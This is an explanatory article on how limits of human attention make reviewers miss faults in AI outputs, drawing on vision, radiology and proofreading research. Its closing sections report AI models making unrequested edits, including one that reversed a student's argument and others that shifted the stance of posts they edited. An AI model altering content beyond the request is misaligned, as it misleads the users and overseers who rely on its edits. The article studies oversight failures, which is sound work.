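# How limits on human attention make reviewers miss problems in AI outputs

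## Attention failures and how they are measured

In human review of AI, a person (the reviewer) checks what an AI system has produced or proposes to do before the result takes effect, and can accept, correct or reject it. Physicians review letters that AI has drafted, programmers review code, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. AHRQ, the United States agency for research on health care quality, describes clinicians as moving from decision-maker to AI reviewer. All of this assumes that the reviewer will notice what is wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

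Suppose an AI system drafts a courteous, well-organised reply to a patient's question, but the draft tells the patient to keep taking a tablet that the physician stopped last month. The physician has the patient's chart open in the next window, yet she reads the draft and sends it. When a colleague shows her the sentence a week later, she sees the fault at once. This problem is common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises an experiment, reported by Biro and colleagues in 2025, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. A fault that a reviewer lets pass is a miss, and the share of faults that reviewers find is their catch rate.

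### Attention and knowledge

Some misses come from a lack of knowledge. A physician who has never learned that two drugs interact will approve a message recommending both, even if she reads slowly and someone underlines the sentence for her. The physician with the stopped tablet had the knowledge she needed but failed to use it. Radiologists end up in court over misses like hers. Such findings are called "retrospectively visible", which *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) explains as visible once someone draws attention to them. This suggests testing for an attention failure by pointing to the fault and seeing whether the reviewer recognises it.

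In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (Shafto, 2015), 48 participants, half around 20 years old and half around 70, proofread passages of about 350 words, with seven minutes for each. Every passage contained 24 errors in spelling, grammar or meaning, and in half of the passages bold italic type marked where the errors were. Participants corrected 83% of the marked errors and 59% of the unmarked ones. They therefore failed to correct 17% of errors even when they knew where to look, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to fix them, and another 24% only when they had to find the errors themselves. By this measure, more than half of the failures on unmarked errors were failures to detect. The split is rough, because participants who saw a mark also knew that something there was wrong.

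A reviewer who has both knowledge and attention can still fail. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cue has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. If the chart is not on the screen, a reviewer who reads the draft carefully still won't learn that the tablet was stopped. The fault then lies in the review protocol, the rules that fix what reviewers see, in what order, for how long, and what they must do before they approve.

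### Five phenomena

Psychologists have named several conditions under which people miss things they can recognise. Five of them come up repeatedly in work on AI review.

*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something visible and unexpected while attending to something else. In one demonstration, many people counting basketball passes overlooked a person in a gorilla suit. A reviewer who checks a report's arithmetic but misses an invented quotation beside it may have made the same kind of mistake.

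*Change blindness* is the failure to notice a difference between two versions of a scene or text. The new version may look normal by itself, so the viewer has to remember the old version or look back at it to notice the difference. In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) mention an extreme visual form. The visual system suppresses so much during an eye movement that people cannot detect a change that happens then.

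The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection as a watch for rare signals goes on. Research on it dates back to the 1940s, with radar screens as the standard example. Time on the task is what matters here: an observer reports a signal early in the watch and misses an equally clear one later. (AHRQ uses the term more loosely, for clinicians who grow less watchful because an AI model rarely errs.)

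Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain a problem. When prevalence is low, people miss a larger share of the problems, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which the share missed rose from about 10% to 30 or 40% when problems were rare. The effect can occur even in short sessions.

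*Automation bias* is accepting a machine's judgment instead of checking for oneself. A reviewer may look straight at a fault and still defer to the machine. AHRQ links the bias to time pressure and heavy workload. An ordinary queue of AI outputs combines several conditions for attention failures, since faults are usually rare and every item is already a machine's answer.

### Signal detection theory

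To measure attention failures, researchers have to assess separately how well a reviewer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones and how readily the reviewer calls an output faulty. Psychologists have used signal detection theory to do this since the 1950s. Flagging a faulty output is a hit, letting one pass is a miss, and flagging a sound output is a false alarm. Researchers need the hit rate H (the catch rate), which is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags.

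Each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is faulty. Faulty outputs give more on average, but the amounts vary, so that the bell curve for faulty outputs overlaps the bell curve for sound ones. The reviewer sets a threshold somewhere along this scale and flags whatever exceeds it. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those centres. If the curves are normal and equally wide, then

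d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A positive c means that the reviewer demands a lot of evidence before calling an output faulty.

If reviewer A catches 90% of faults and flags 10% of sound outputs, A's d' is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and A's c is 0. If reviewer B catches 70% of faults and flags 2% of sound outputs, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so B's d' is about 2.58 and B's c is about 0.76. The table shows the results if each reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty.

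| | d' | c | Faults missed (of 50) | Sound outputs flagged (of 950) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 2.56 | 0 | 5 | 95 | 90.0% |
| Reviewer B | 2.58 | 0.76 | 15 | 19 | 96.6% |

B distinguishes faulty outputs from sound ones as well as A does, but lets through three times as many faults. B still has the higher accuracy score, because sound outputs are so common that avoiding false alarms affects the score more than catching faults does. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on AI-assisted decisions: people using two differently designed systems can perform equally well even though the designs change how much evidence they require before deciding. Domain expertise did not protect them from this shift.

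If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the best criterion is the one that gives the fewest errors overall, c = ln[(1 − p)/p]/d', where p is the prevalence. With p at 0.05 and d' at 2.56, c is 1.15. This is stricter than B's criterion, so it would be wrong to call B careless. A reviewer who adopts a criterion of 1.15 misses about 45% of the faults. A's neutral criterion is best only when a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. Missing a wrong drug instruction may well be at least that harmful, but a reviewer who is delayed by every false alarm and never hears about the misses has little reason to act as though it were.

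The two measures also help to tell the phenomena apart. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search and found that rare targets strongly raise the criterion but do not consistently change sensitivity. The evidence on the vigilance decrement is less settled. Much of the older work attributed it to a loss of sensitivity, but Wolfe and colleagues cite more recent findings that point to a change in the criterion.

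A catch rate alone cannot settle such questions. A reviewer who catches 30% of faults has a d' of 1.53 if they also flag 2% of sound outputs, but only 0.15, barely better than guessing, if they flag 25%. Experiments therefore need sound items as well as faulty ones. For decades, research on inattentional blindness lacked the equivalent, which is trials on which nothing unexpected appears. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes five experiments, with 25,000 participants in total, that added such trials. In the last experiment, 71% of people who had been shown an unexpected object said they noticed something unusual, as did about 7% of people who had been shown none. This gives a c of 0.45, a clear reluctance to say yes. In another experiment, people who denied noticing anything had to guess on which side an extra line had appeared, and 64% guessed correctly,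 compared with the 50% expected by chance. Part of what looks like blindness is therefore caution about reporting weak evidence. Because each person contributed only one trial, the effect holds for the group and does not show that any particular person saw the line.

### When a searcher stops looking

So far, each output has required a single judgment. With a long document or a large code change, the reviewer must also decide when to stop, since there is no sign that the last fault has been found. The quitting threshold is the point at which a searcher who has found nothing gives up and answers that nothing is there. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* uses the example of searching for lost car keys, where moving on to the next room saves time but risks leaving the keys behind. The quitting threshold is separate from the criterion, but both change when targets are rare. Searchers then demand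 more evidence for each item and also stop sooner.

People can set a sensible threshold for ending a search if they learn about their misses. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, point out that outside the laboratory people often don't, and may know only about the targets they found. According to the paper's title, the time it takes to find a target then affects how long people keep looking when there is none. Reviewers of AI outputs are in much the same position with silent defects, which trigger no failed test, error message or other warning. If the faults they catch are quick to find, they may learn to stop early.

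Wolfe and colleagues argue that the visual system also has a timer for each item. Attention can handle only a few items at a time, so the system has to drop any item it cannot identify quickly. Their evidence comes from searches in which people looked for specific objects (this shoe, this bell) and categories (any fruit, any animal) in the same display. Recognising a lemon as a fruit takes longer than recognising a particular shoe. When the specific targets were much more common, people missed the categorical ones at seven times the rate, although there was no reason to think that the categorical targets received attention less often. The same may apply to review, where checking whether a total matches the invoice is a search for a specific target, while checking whether anything is wrong is a search for an extremely broad category.

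### From images to text and code

Most of these experiments used pictures, but most AI outputs are text. Wolfe and colleagues argue that this difference matters less than it seems, and that missed gorillas, typos and search targets share a cause. In their model, the eye rests on a spot for about a quarter of a second, long enough to identify perhaps 8 to 12 of some 17 letters within view. The viewer's expectations direct attention towards some items and away from others. Items that are hard to identify quickly get dropped, but the viewer experiences the most probable version of the scene, without gaps, and so doesn't notice having missed anything. Proofreading fits this model fairly well, because typos are rare and the reader wants to finish.

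There is good evidence that readers sometimes look at errors without noticing them. *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021) reviews eye-tracking experiments in which people read single sentences and, after some of them, answered whether anything had been wrong. They noticed a doubled "the" 46% of the time, and only 66% of the time when their eyes had landed on both copies. When they missed it, their eye movements were indistinguishable from those of people reading a correct sentence.

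But the same readers noticed a doubled noun about 90% of the time, even though a noun is not twice as visible as an article. Huang and Staub favour a linguistic explanation, in which readers infer what the writer probably meant and repair the text before they become aware of the error. The inference depends on how likely each possible message is and how easily a slip could have turned it into the words on the page. This agrees with Wolfe and colleagues that people perceive what is probable, but it makes the reader's knowledge of language part of the cause, whereas the visual model relies on limits of selection and time. If this explanation is right, fluent prose from an AI system with a good record would make reviewers prone to such repairs.

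Nartker and colleagues welcome the unified model but add that the misses it covers differ. They distinguish six ways of failing to see and relate them to the model's stages. These include seeing something and forgetting it, seeing it but lacking the confidence to report it, and never processing it at all. Training or different incentives can loosen a criterion for reporting that is too strict, while a memory failure needs rehearsal or a cue, and a perceptual limit needs a different display. Using one label for all these failures could hide which remedy a review protocol needs.

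According to Wolfe and colleagues, misses are partly random, so a second reader will find some of what the first one missed. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) distinguishes these random errors from deterministic ones, which recur whenever a target is in a particular place in a particular scene. A second reader should help much less if the wording of a text leads every reader to correct the same error without noticing it.

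An effect may even change direction between tasks. Caruso and colleagues note that when people sort items into categories one at a time, without feedback, and one category becomes rare, they tend to widen that category. That would produce more false alarms and fewer misses, the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. Judging a stream of short AI messages as acceptable or not seems much like sorting, and reviewers seldom get feedback. Looking for problems in a 40-page report is closer to search, so it seems unsafe to assume that rarity has the same effect on both tasks.

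None of these experiments used program code or chains of reasoning. Shafto's breakdown by type of error is probably the nearest guide: people corrected 76% of unmarked spelling errors, which sit inside one word, but 63% of grammar errors and only 39% of errors in meaning, such as snow that is "never" building up on a mountain whose ice is sliding downhill under its weight. To catch a bug that depends on two distant lines of code, or a conclusion that contradicts an assumption made a page earlier, a reviewer must make the same kind of connection over a longer distance. Still, guesses about which errors will be hard to catch can be wrong. Readers noticed a missing "the" more often than a doubled one, and Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as outright errors, even though an omission leaves nothing on the page to look at.

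## Radiologists who missed a gorilla in a lung scan

To study inattentional blindness, psychologists give people an absorbing task and then show them something unrelated to it. Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, who coined the term, flashed a cross on a screen and asked which of its arms was longer. After a few rounds, a second shape appeared with the cross, and between 25% and 75% of people missed it, depending on the conditions. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed in 1999 that people also miss things that stay in view. In their video, a person in a gorilla suit walks through a basketball game for about five seconds, yet about half of the people counting passes don't notice.

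In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe tested 24 radiologists on a task similar to their daily work. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of 14 papers, describes the experiment. The radiologists scrolled through five chest CT scans, looking for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Afterwards, the experimenters asked three increasingly specific questions about what the radiologists had noticed. Twenty of the 24 had missed the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

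These radiologists looked at the gorilla but failed to recognize it. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) applies the same two stages, attention and then recognition, to people who miss small AI edits to images. A record of which pages a reviewer opened, or even of where her eyes went, is therefore poor evidence that she checked what was there.

Drew and his colleagues also tested 25 people with no medical training, who found fewer nodules than the radiologists did. All 25 missed the gorilla. Only four of the 49 participants noticed it, all of them radiologists. This is only weak evidence that training helped, because chance alone would put all four among the radiologists about one time in 20.

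### A real tumour

A gorilla is not a clinical finding, so Drew's group went on to use abnormalities that matter to patients. In *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Williams, Carrigan and colleagues asked 50 radiologists, about half of them still in training, to click on every lung nodule of at least 3 mm in a series of chest scans. The last scan came from a patient who also had swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across. Thirty-three radiologists missed the mass and 15 missed the lymph nodes.

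To find out whether the abnormalities were hard to see, the team showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists and gave them a list of findings to tick, including a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. This time one radiologist missed the mass and three missed the lymph nodes. Nobody ticked either finding on a normal scan, so these radiologists weren't just ticking everything on the list.

The comparison is limited because the list both widened the task and named the answer, and the study can't separate the two effects. The second group also worked online on their own computers, and the study used only one scan. Still, some of the results suggest that telling reviewers to be more careful may not help. Radiologists who missed the mass had as much experience as those who saw it, found as many nodules, and did not clearly differ in how long they spent on the scan or how much of it they examined.

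Hults and colleagues doubt that this was a clean test of inattentional blindness. Radiologists are supposed to report incidental findings, meaning abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan, so some of them may have been partly looking for one. Anyone who spotted the lymph nodes also had a reason to look for something else. Hults and colleagues found problems of this kind in all 14 papers they reviewed. Many of the studies showed people several surprises in one session or never stated who counted as having noticed. The share of people who noticed ranged from zero to over 90%, so there is no typical rate to apply to other work. They conclude that clinicians do miss critical things while absorbed in a task, but that many of these misses may come from divided attention, where people know they have several things to watch for and can't watch for all of them.

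Tests of attention help predict who does well when people deliberately divide their attention. But a meta-analysis of 38 articles, which Hults and colleagues cite, found little evidence that measures of cognitive ability predict who notices something unexpected. An organisation might therefore be able to select reviewers who are good at finding known kinds of fault, but it probably can't select people who will notice a kind that nobody mentioned to them.

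### Attentional set

An *attentional set* consists of the features or categories that a task leads someone to look for. When people follow black shapes around a screen and ignore white ones, they notice an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one. The pattern reverses when they follow the white shapes. In one experiment in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, 29% of people missed an unexpected shape in the colour they were following, while 87% missed one in the colour they were ignoring.

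A clinical question can have a similar effect. Hults and colleagues mention a case in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object after being asked to rule out a melanoma. They also cite a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine read overlooked the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

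Tools that guide the eye may narrow attention further. In an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, which Hults and colleagues review, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a head, some with the outlines of nerves and arteries drawn over the picture. The outlines made them more accurate, but only one of the 15 people who saw them noticed either a stray screw or an optic nerve that was out of place, compared with 12 of the 17 who had the ordinary picture. A later study, in which surgeons only watched a video, found no such effect. Workload did matter in that study. Of those who simply watched, 47% noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 8% of those who had to count instrument movements. An AI tool that highlights doubtful passages could plausibly make reviewers less likely to notice faults in the rest of the text, especially if the highlighted passages take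 effort to judge.

The experiment closest to AI review used written reports. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four radiology reports and 12 minutes to list the abnormalities and suggest next steps. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. About half of the physicians got a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them marked it. The others got a sentence about pupils reacting normally to light, which a scan cannot show, and 22% of them marked it.

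The physicians were looking for abnormal findings and passing over normal ones, and the medical sentence described normal pupils. The result therefore need not contradict the experiments with grey shapes, even though that sentence was more like the material they were reading. Some physicians may also have noticed the sentence but not reported it, since the form asked about abnormalities and not about mistakes in the report. Only one of the 90 mentioned contacting the radiology department.

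The stated task doesn't always have this effect. In another study, Drew's group told radiologists that the patients were either liver donors or kidney donors. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly, but they found 44% of the abnormalities overall, and their detection rate didn't differ significantly between the two organs. They had been asked to report any region that concerned them, which may have kept their attentional set broad.

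Suppose a pharmacist is asked to check the citations in an AI-written report on heart drugs. One sentence gives ten times the correct dose and ends with a reference. Her eyes pass over the number on the way to the reference. She confirms that the cited article exists and concerns the right drug, then moves on. She would recognise the dose as dangerous if someone read it aloud, but she is looking for bad citations, and a wrong dose looks much like a right one. Anyone who sees her approval may assume that it covers the whole report. Nobody has run this exact experiment, so the example is an inference from the lung scans and the sentence about pupils.

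### Partial protection from expertise

The pharmacist's training probably protects her less than one would expect. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected item. The odds ratio was 1.33 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 2.28), which is consistent with anything from a small harm to a substantial benefit from expertise. Whether the item belonged to the experts' own field made no notable difference.

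Individual studies differ on whether experts notice more than novices. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. But in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a large gorilla in a fingerprint, and professional analysts missed it more often than novices did. Robson and Tangen think this reflects the analysts' skill, because experts filter out what is irrelevant to the comparison. In a video of an operation, 83% of medical students noticed that the patient's head moved, compared with 42% of anaesthesiologists.

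Hults and colleagues raise a possibility that could reconcile these results, which is that experience helps by changing what people search for, so that an item is no longer unexpected. An experienced officer looks for guns. A pharmacist who has seen AI systems get doses wrong will probably glance at the doses regardless of her instructions, but her experience may not help her notice a kind of fault she has never seen.

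### Noticing without reporting

Most of these rates rest on what people say afterwards, and *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* challenges that measure. In its experiments, people who denied noticing an object still guessed its features better than chance. One experiment also asked for confidence, to check whether unsure participants produced this result. A group of 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing unusual still picked the correct side more often than chance, with a d' of 0.34, or roughly 60% correct.

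The trace can be much weaker than that. In the largest experiment, the object moved across the screen for five seconds while people counted the bounces of other shapes. Those who denied noticing it had a sensitivity (d') of 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for its shape, equivalent to about 52% and 55% correct for someone with no bias towards either answer. They did no better than chance at saying which side it had been on.

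Some misses in review may therefore happen because a reviewer notices something but doesn't report it. To reject an AI output, a reviewer often has to stop work, write down what is wrong and perhaps defend that judgment. If she has only a faint sense that a paragraph was odd, she may well say nothing. Asking directly can get people to report more. In a second experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 7 of 25 surgeons and trainees who had their guidance on a separate monitor said they had noticed something unusual, but 15 said yes when asked about a screw. Some of them may have been going along with the suggestion, since there was no comparison group without a screw.

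A review protocol could let reviewers mark a passage as doubtful without giving a reason, and pass it to a colleague. This should lower their criterion for reporting a fault but also cause more false alarms, though none of these studies tested it on reviewers. It would do little to catch a fault that reviewers had registered so weakly that only 52% of their guesses about it were correct.

### Checklists, separate passes and an open look

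If the task shapes what people notice, it makes sense to change the task. In *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020) tested three such changes on small groups of people with no medical training. Participants did a mixed search of the kind Wolfe and colleagues cite, looking for three particular photographs and for anything from three categories. The photographs stood in for the suspected diagnosis and the categories for incidental findings. Everyone knew all six targets, so this was a test of divided attention.

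Reminders made no difference. Every so often, a red box marked one object and people said whether it was a target. They recognised 98% of the marked targets, so they hadn't forgotten the categories, but they still missed about 30% of the category targets when they had to search.

Asking about the categories separately didn't help either. People first answered whether any of the photographs was present and then, with the display still on the screen, whether anything from the categories was. They missed 35% of the category targets. They took a little over two seconds to give the first answer and about one second to give the second, so anyone who had not already found a category target searched only cursorily for one. Reviewers may give an equally cursory answer to an extra question at the end of a form.

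Only a full checklist reduced the misses. When people had to answer yes or no for each of the six targets, they missed about 18% of the category targets. Each display took about 8.5 seconds, nearly three times as long as with two questions, though some of that time was spent clicking. The checklist may not explain the whole reduction, because category targets appeared in 18% of these displays and 10% of the displays in the other experiments, and people miss rare targets more often.

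Evidence from medical images is weaker. In *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students* (Kok, Abed and Robben, 2017), 40 students read 18 chest X-rays. On images with several abnormalities, the 20 students who had a checklist found 50% of them and the other 20 found 42%. The checklist made no significant difference on images with a single abnormality, but there were only three such images. Kok and colleagues also cite a study in which checklists hindered experienced radiologists, and another in which checking a diagnosis against a list helped only if physicians could look at the evidence again. By analogy, a reviewer who fills in a checklist about an AI report should still have the report and its sources open.

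A checklist covers only the faults that its author thought of. The line "Is every dose correct?" would probably have prevented the pharmacist's mistake. A list that leaves out doses might make things worse by giving her other things to look for. Some of Kok's students similarly worried that an incomplete list could mislead them. Telling people to check everything in a fixed order may not solve this problem. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes a study in which students trained to do so inspected more of each X-ray but interpreted the images no better.

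Making a separate pass for each question, such as one for citations and another for doses, demands more of a reviewer than adding a second question, because each pass means rereading the whole output. None of these experiments tested separate passes. Williams and colleagues suggest that checklists could let clinicians concentrate on one task at a time, but they didn't test this. It is somewhat encouraging that 29 of 30 radiologists in their second group found the breast mass when it was on their list. Because of the extra reading, a protocol could include separate passes only for the faults that would do the most harm.

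To catch faults that nobody thought to list, a reviewer can read the output without looking for anything in particular. The hurried second answers in the experiment by Nartker and colleagues suggest doing this first, though many people would leave it until last. Some clinicians told the researchers that they look at an image before finding out why they are being asked to evaluate it, and the researchers propose testing that order in a later experiment. In AI review, the pharmacist would read the report as its eventual reader would, before seeing the instruction about citations.

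A final open-ended check might work better if someone else did it. Hults and colleagues suggest adding people with different expectations or goals, again without a direct test. If the second checker is an AI model, it also needs a different prompt. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that leave out safety-critical information when given a narrow task, even though they report it when given an open prompt.

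## Unrequested changes in documents edited by AI

Some unrequested changes can be found only by comparing the edited document with the original. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI system to tidy the prose of a lease, and the new version gives the tenant 30 days' notice where the old one gave 90. The new clause is grammatical and ordinary, so nothing in it looks out of place, as a gorilla does in a lung scan. The lawyer may therefore miss the change through change blindness, even after reading the new version carefully.

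### Flickering pictures and a swapped stranger

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, alternated two versions of a photograph until the viewer found the difference. Each picture appeared for about a quarter of a second, followed by a blank grey screen for 80 milliseconds. In the second version, an object had vanished, moved or changed colour. The viewers, ten in each experiment, knew that something would change and pressed a key when they saw what it was.

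Five other people had described the photographs beforehand. When the change affected something at least three of them had mentioned, viewers took 4.7 seconds on average to find it. When it affected something none of them had mentioned, viewers took 10.9 seconds, even though these changes covered a larger area. A few changes took more than 50 seconds. Without the blank screens, viewers needed 0.9 seconds.

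Normally a change causes a small flicker of motion that attracts attention to it. The blank screen makes the entire picture flicker, which hides that motion, so the viewer has to search the picture part by part. Rensink and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. Showing each version for longer barely helped, so the problem wasn't just too little time to take in the picture. Viewers found the change much faster when told which part would change, so the changes weren't hard to see.

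Simons and Levin's 1998 paper, *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction*, describes an experiment in which an experimenter with a map asked pedestrians on a campus for directions. Two people carrying a door walked between them, and a second experimenter took the first one's place behind it. The two experimenters differed in height, voice and clothing, but only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed the change. All seven were students of about the experimenters' age. When the experimenters dressed as construction workers and approached only students, 4 of 12 noticed. One student who didn't notice explained that she had just seen a construction worker. She had apparently remembered a category that fitted both people. A lawyer who remembers a clause as "the one about notice" may miss a change from 30 days to 90 for the same reason.

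Reviewers may miss a change even if they remember the original detail. In *Change Blindness*, Simons and Ambinder (2005) conclude from the research that when nothing draws attention to a change, people have to encode the relevant detail, remember it and compare it with what they now see. In some experiments, people who had missed a change could still recognise both the old and the new object at better than chance, so they had the information but hadn't compared it. Similarly, the lawyer might answer "90 days" if asked about the original, and still read past "30 days" in the edited version.

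AI editing removes the local signal much as the blank screen does. The user submits a document, waits, and gets back a complete new version, so she sees no movement where the figure changed. Unlike the pedestrians, she can go back to the old version, but she will do so only if she thinks she needs to.

### Confidence about noticing changes

Most people think they would notice a change. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) cites an earlier study in which people put their chance of noticing certain changes at 83%, when only 11% of viewers had noticed them. In the paper's first experiment, 102 students searched a photograph of a room or a table for a pair of glasses. When they finished, the picture blinked and one object changed into another. When asked what had changed, 38% of them knew. Of 22 students who were looking for changes from the start, 91% found most of them.

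Other students saw the same changes with arrows pointing at them and judged whether they would have noticed without the arrows. 83% predicted they would have noticed most of the unexpected changes. Their predictions were almost the same whether they imagined looking for a change or not expecting one, although actual performance differed greatly between the two. In a second experiment, telling people about the search for glasses did not make their predictions more modest.

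The number of objects also made a large difference. Among students who were busy with the glasses, 65% noticed the change when the photograph had four objects and 9% did when it had ten. Among students who were looking for changes, the share fell from 96% to 50%. A page of a lease contains far more than ten details that could change, though text differs from a photograph and a reader can take as long as she likes over it.

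People can overestimate how many others will notice a subtle change and underestimate how many will notice an obvious one. In *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments*, Ortega, Montañes and colleagues (2021) used a card trick in which the magician secretly swaps the cards. When the swap was subtle, 22.5% of viewers noticed it, and when it was obvious, 72.5% did. People who knew about the swaps in advance guessed about 41% and 51%. Viewers who had spotted a swap estimated that nearly twice as many others would spot it as viewers who had missed it did. A manager who decides how closely staff should check AI edits has usually heard of a bad edit because somebody pointed it out to her. It then looks easy to see, so she may conclude that a quick read of the new version is enough.

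### What models change over many edits

The harm from skimming a document edited by AI depends on how often AI systems make changes nobody requested. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville introduced DELEGATE-52, a test that covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, subtitles, music notation and computer code. They gave 19 language models real documents and a series of substantial editing tasks.

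Checking thousands of edited documents by hand would have been impractical, so Laban and colleagues used tasks that can be undone. A model might be asked to split an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a fresh session, to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. If it does both perfectly, the result matches the original, so any mismatch is an error. Ten consecutive round trips make 20 interactions, each starting from the output of the last.

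For each kind of document, the researchers wrote a program that scores the match by extracting the contents and comparing them with the original. For a recipe, ingredients count for 40% of the score, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it a lot. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the three best models and for GPT 4o, an older model. The last column is the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

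| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions | Runs with a severe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

The best three models therefore lost about 25% on average. About 80% of the total loss across all models came from the severe errors, and between those errors the documents often came through a round trip almost intact. A reviewer who finds no problems in the first edit or two has therefore learned little about the tenth. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 6.5% of runs had a severe error in the first round trip.

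When editing documents, weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept the entries but introduced errors into them. A reviewer may well notice that a ledger has shrunk by a third, but one of the right length with a few wrong amounts looks just like a correct ledger. Those errors go unnoticed unless a program checks the totals.

The score depends on how the researchers weighted each part, so a loss of 25 points doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Some of the errors happened on the return leg, which an ordinary user would never request. Nobody corrected anything along the way, and the tasks involved much more reorganisation than proofreading does. Results also varied widely between fields. Of the 19 models, 17 handled Python code without loss, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98 points in only 11 of the 52 fields.

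The figures are also from early 2026, and stronger models have come out since. GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 are only 16 months apart, so current models probably do a good deal better. The average document would then contain fewer errors, but the reviewer's job might not get easier, because she would have less reason to expect an error.

### Grammar corrections that changed the argument

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can proofread without making unrequested changes. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Three models revised the essays under various instructions. One instruction was to make only necessary corrections, and another was to fix the grammar without changing the content.

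One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for these cars. Claude Haiku, told to correct grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It replaced "perks" and "cons" with more formal synonyms but swapped them, reversing the student's claim. It also dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. The new sentence doesn't make sense, because it still concludes that America isn't ready, but it reads smoothly enough that a hurried reader could fill in the missing logic.

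Abdulhai and colleagues compared the revisions across the whole set using embeddings, which represent texts as points in space so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The models' revisions moved the essays further than the students' own revisions did, and in a common direction. But a change of style can also move a text in that space. The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, some of which concerned its argument, so a model that altered the argument may have been acting on them. The reversed comparison is clearer evidence of changed meaning, but one example can't show how often meaning changes.

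Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, looked for smaller shifts. They asked nine models to improve social media posts on contested subjects while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers rated each post before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). On average, Gemma 3, a Google model, moved posts towards support for every topic in the main test, including feminism and action on climate change, except atheism, where it moved them towards opposition. Most of the other models showed similar patterns. The sample had equal numbers of supporters and opponents where the data allowed, so if the edits had only sharpened the wording, the shifts in the two groups would have largely cancelled out.

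The researchers excluded edits that reversed a writer's position from their main analysis, reasoning that few people would post them. The remaining edits changed how strongly a position was stated. In the paper's opening example, a remark that AI "might be a useful tool" in schools becomes a call to embrace it. The writer may prefer the new version, and it would be hard to call any single edit a fault. The edits' lean toward one side shows up only in the average over many posts, so checking one post, however carefully, won't reveal it. Whoever runs the editing tool would have to score a large sample of posts before and after editing, as the researchers did. Asking the model for its opinion is a poor substitute, because its opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with the lean of its edits, and on atheism the two pointed in opposite directions.

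### The missing experiment

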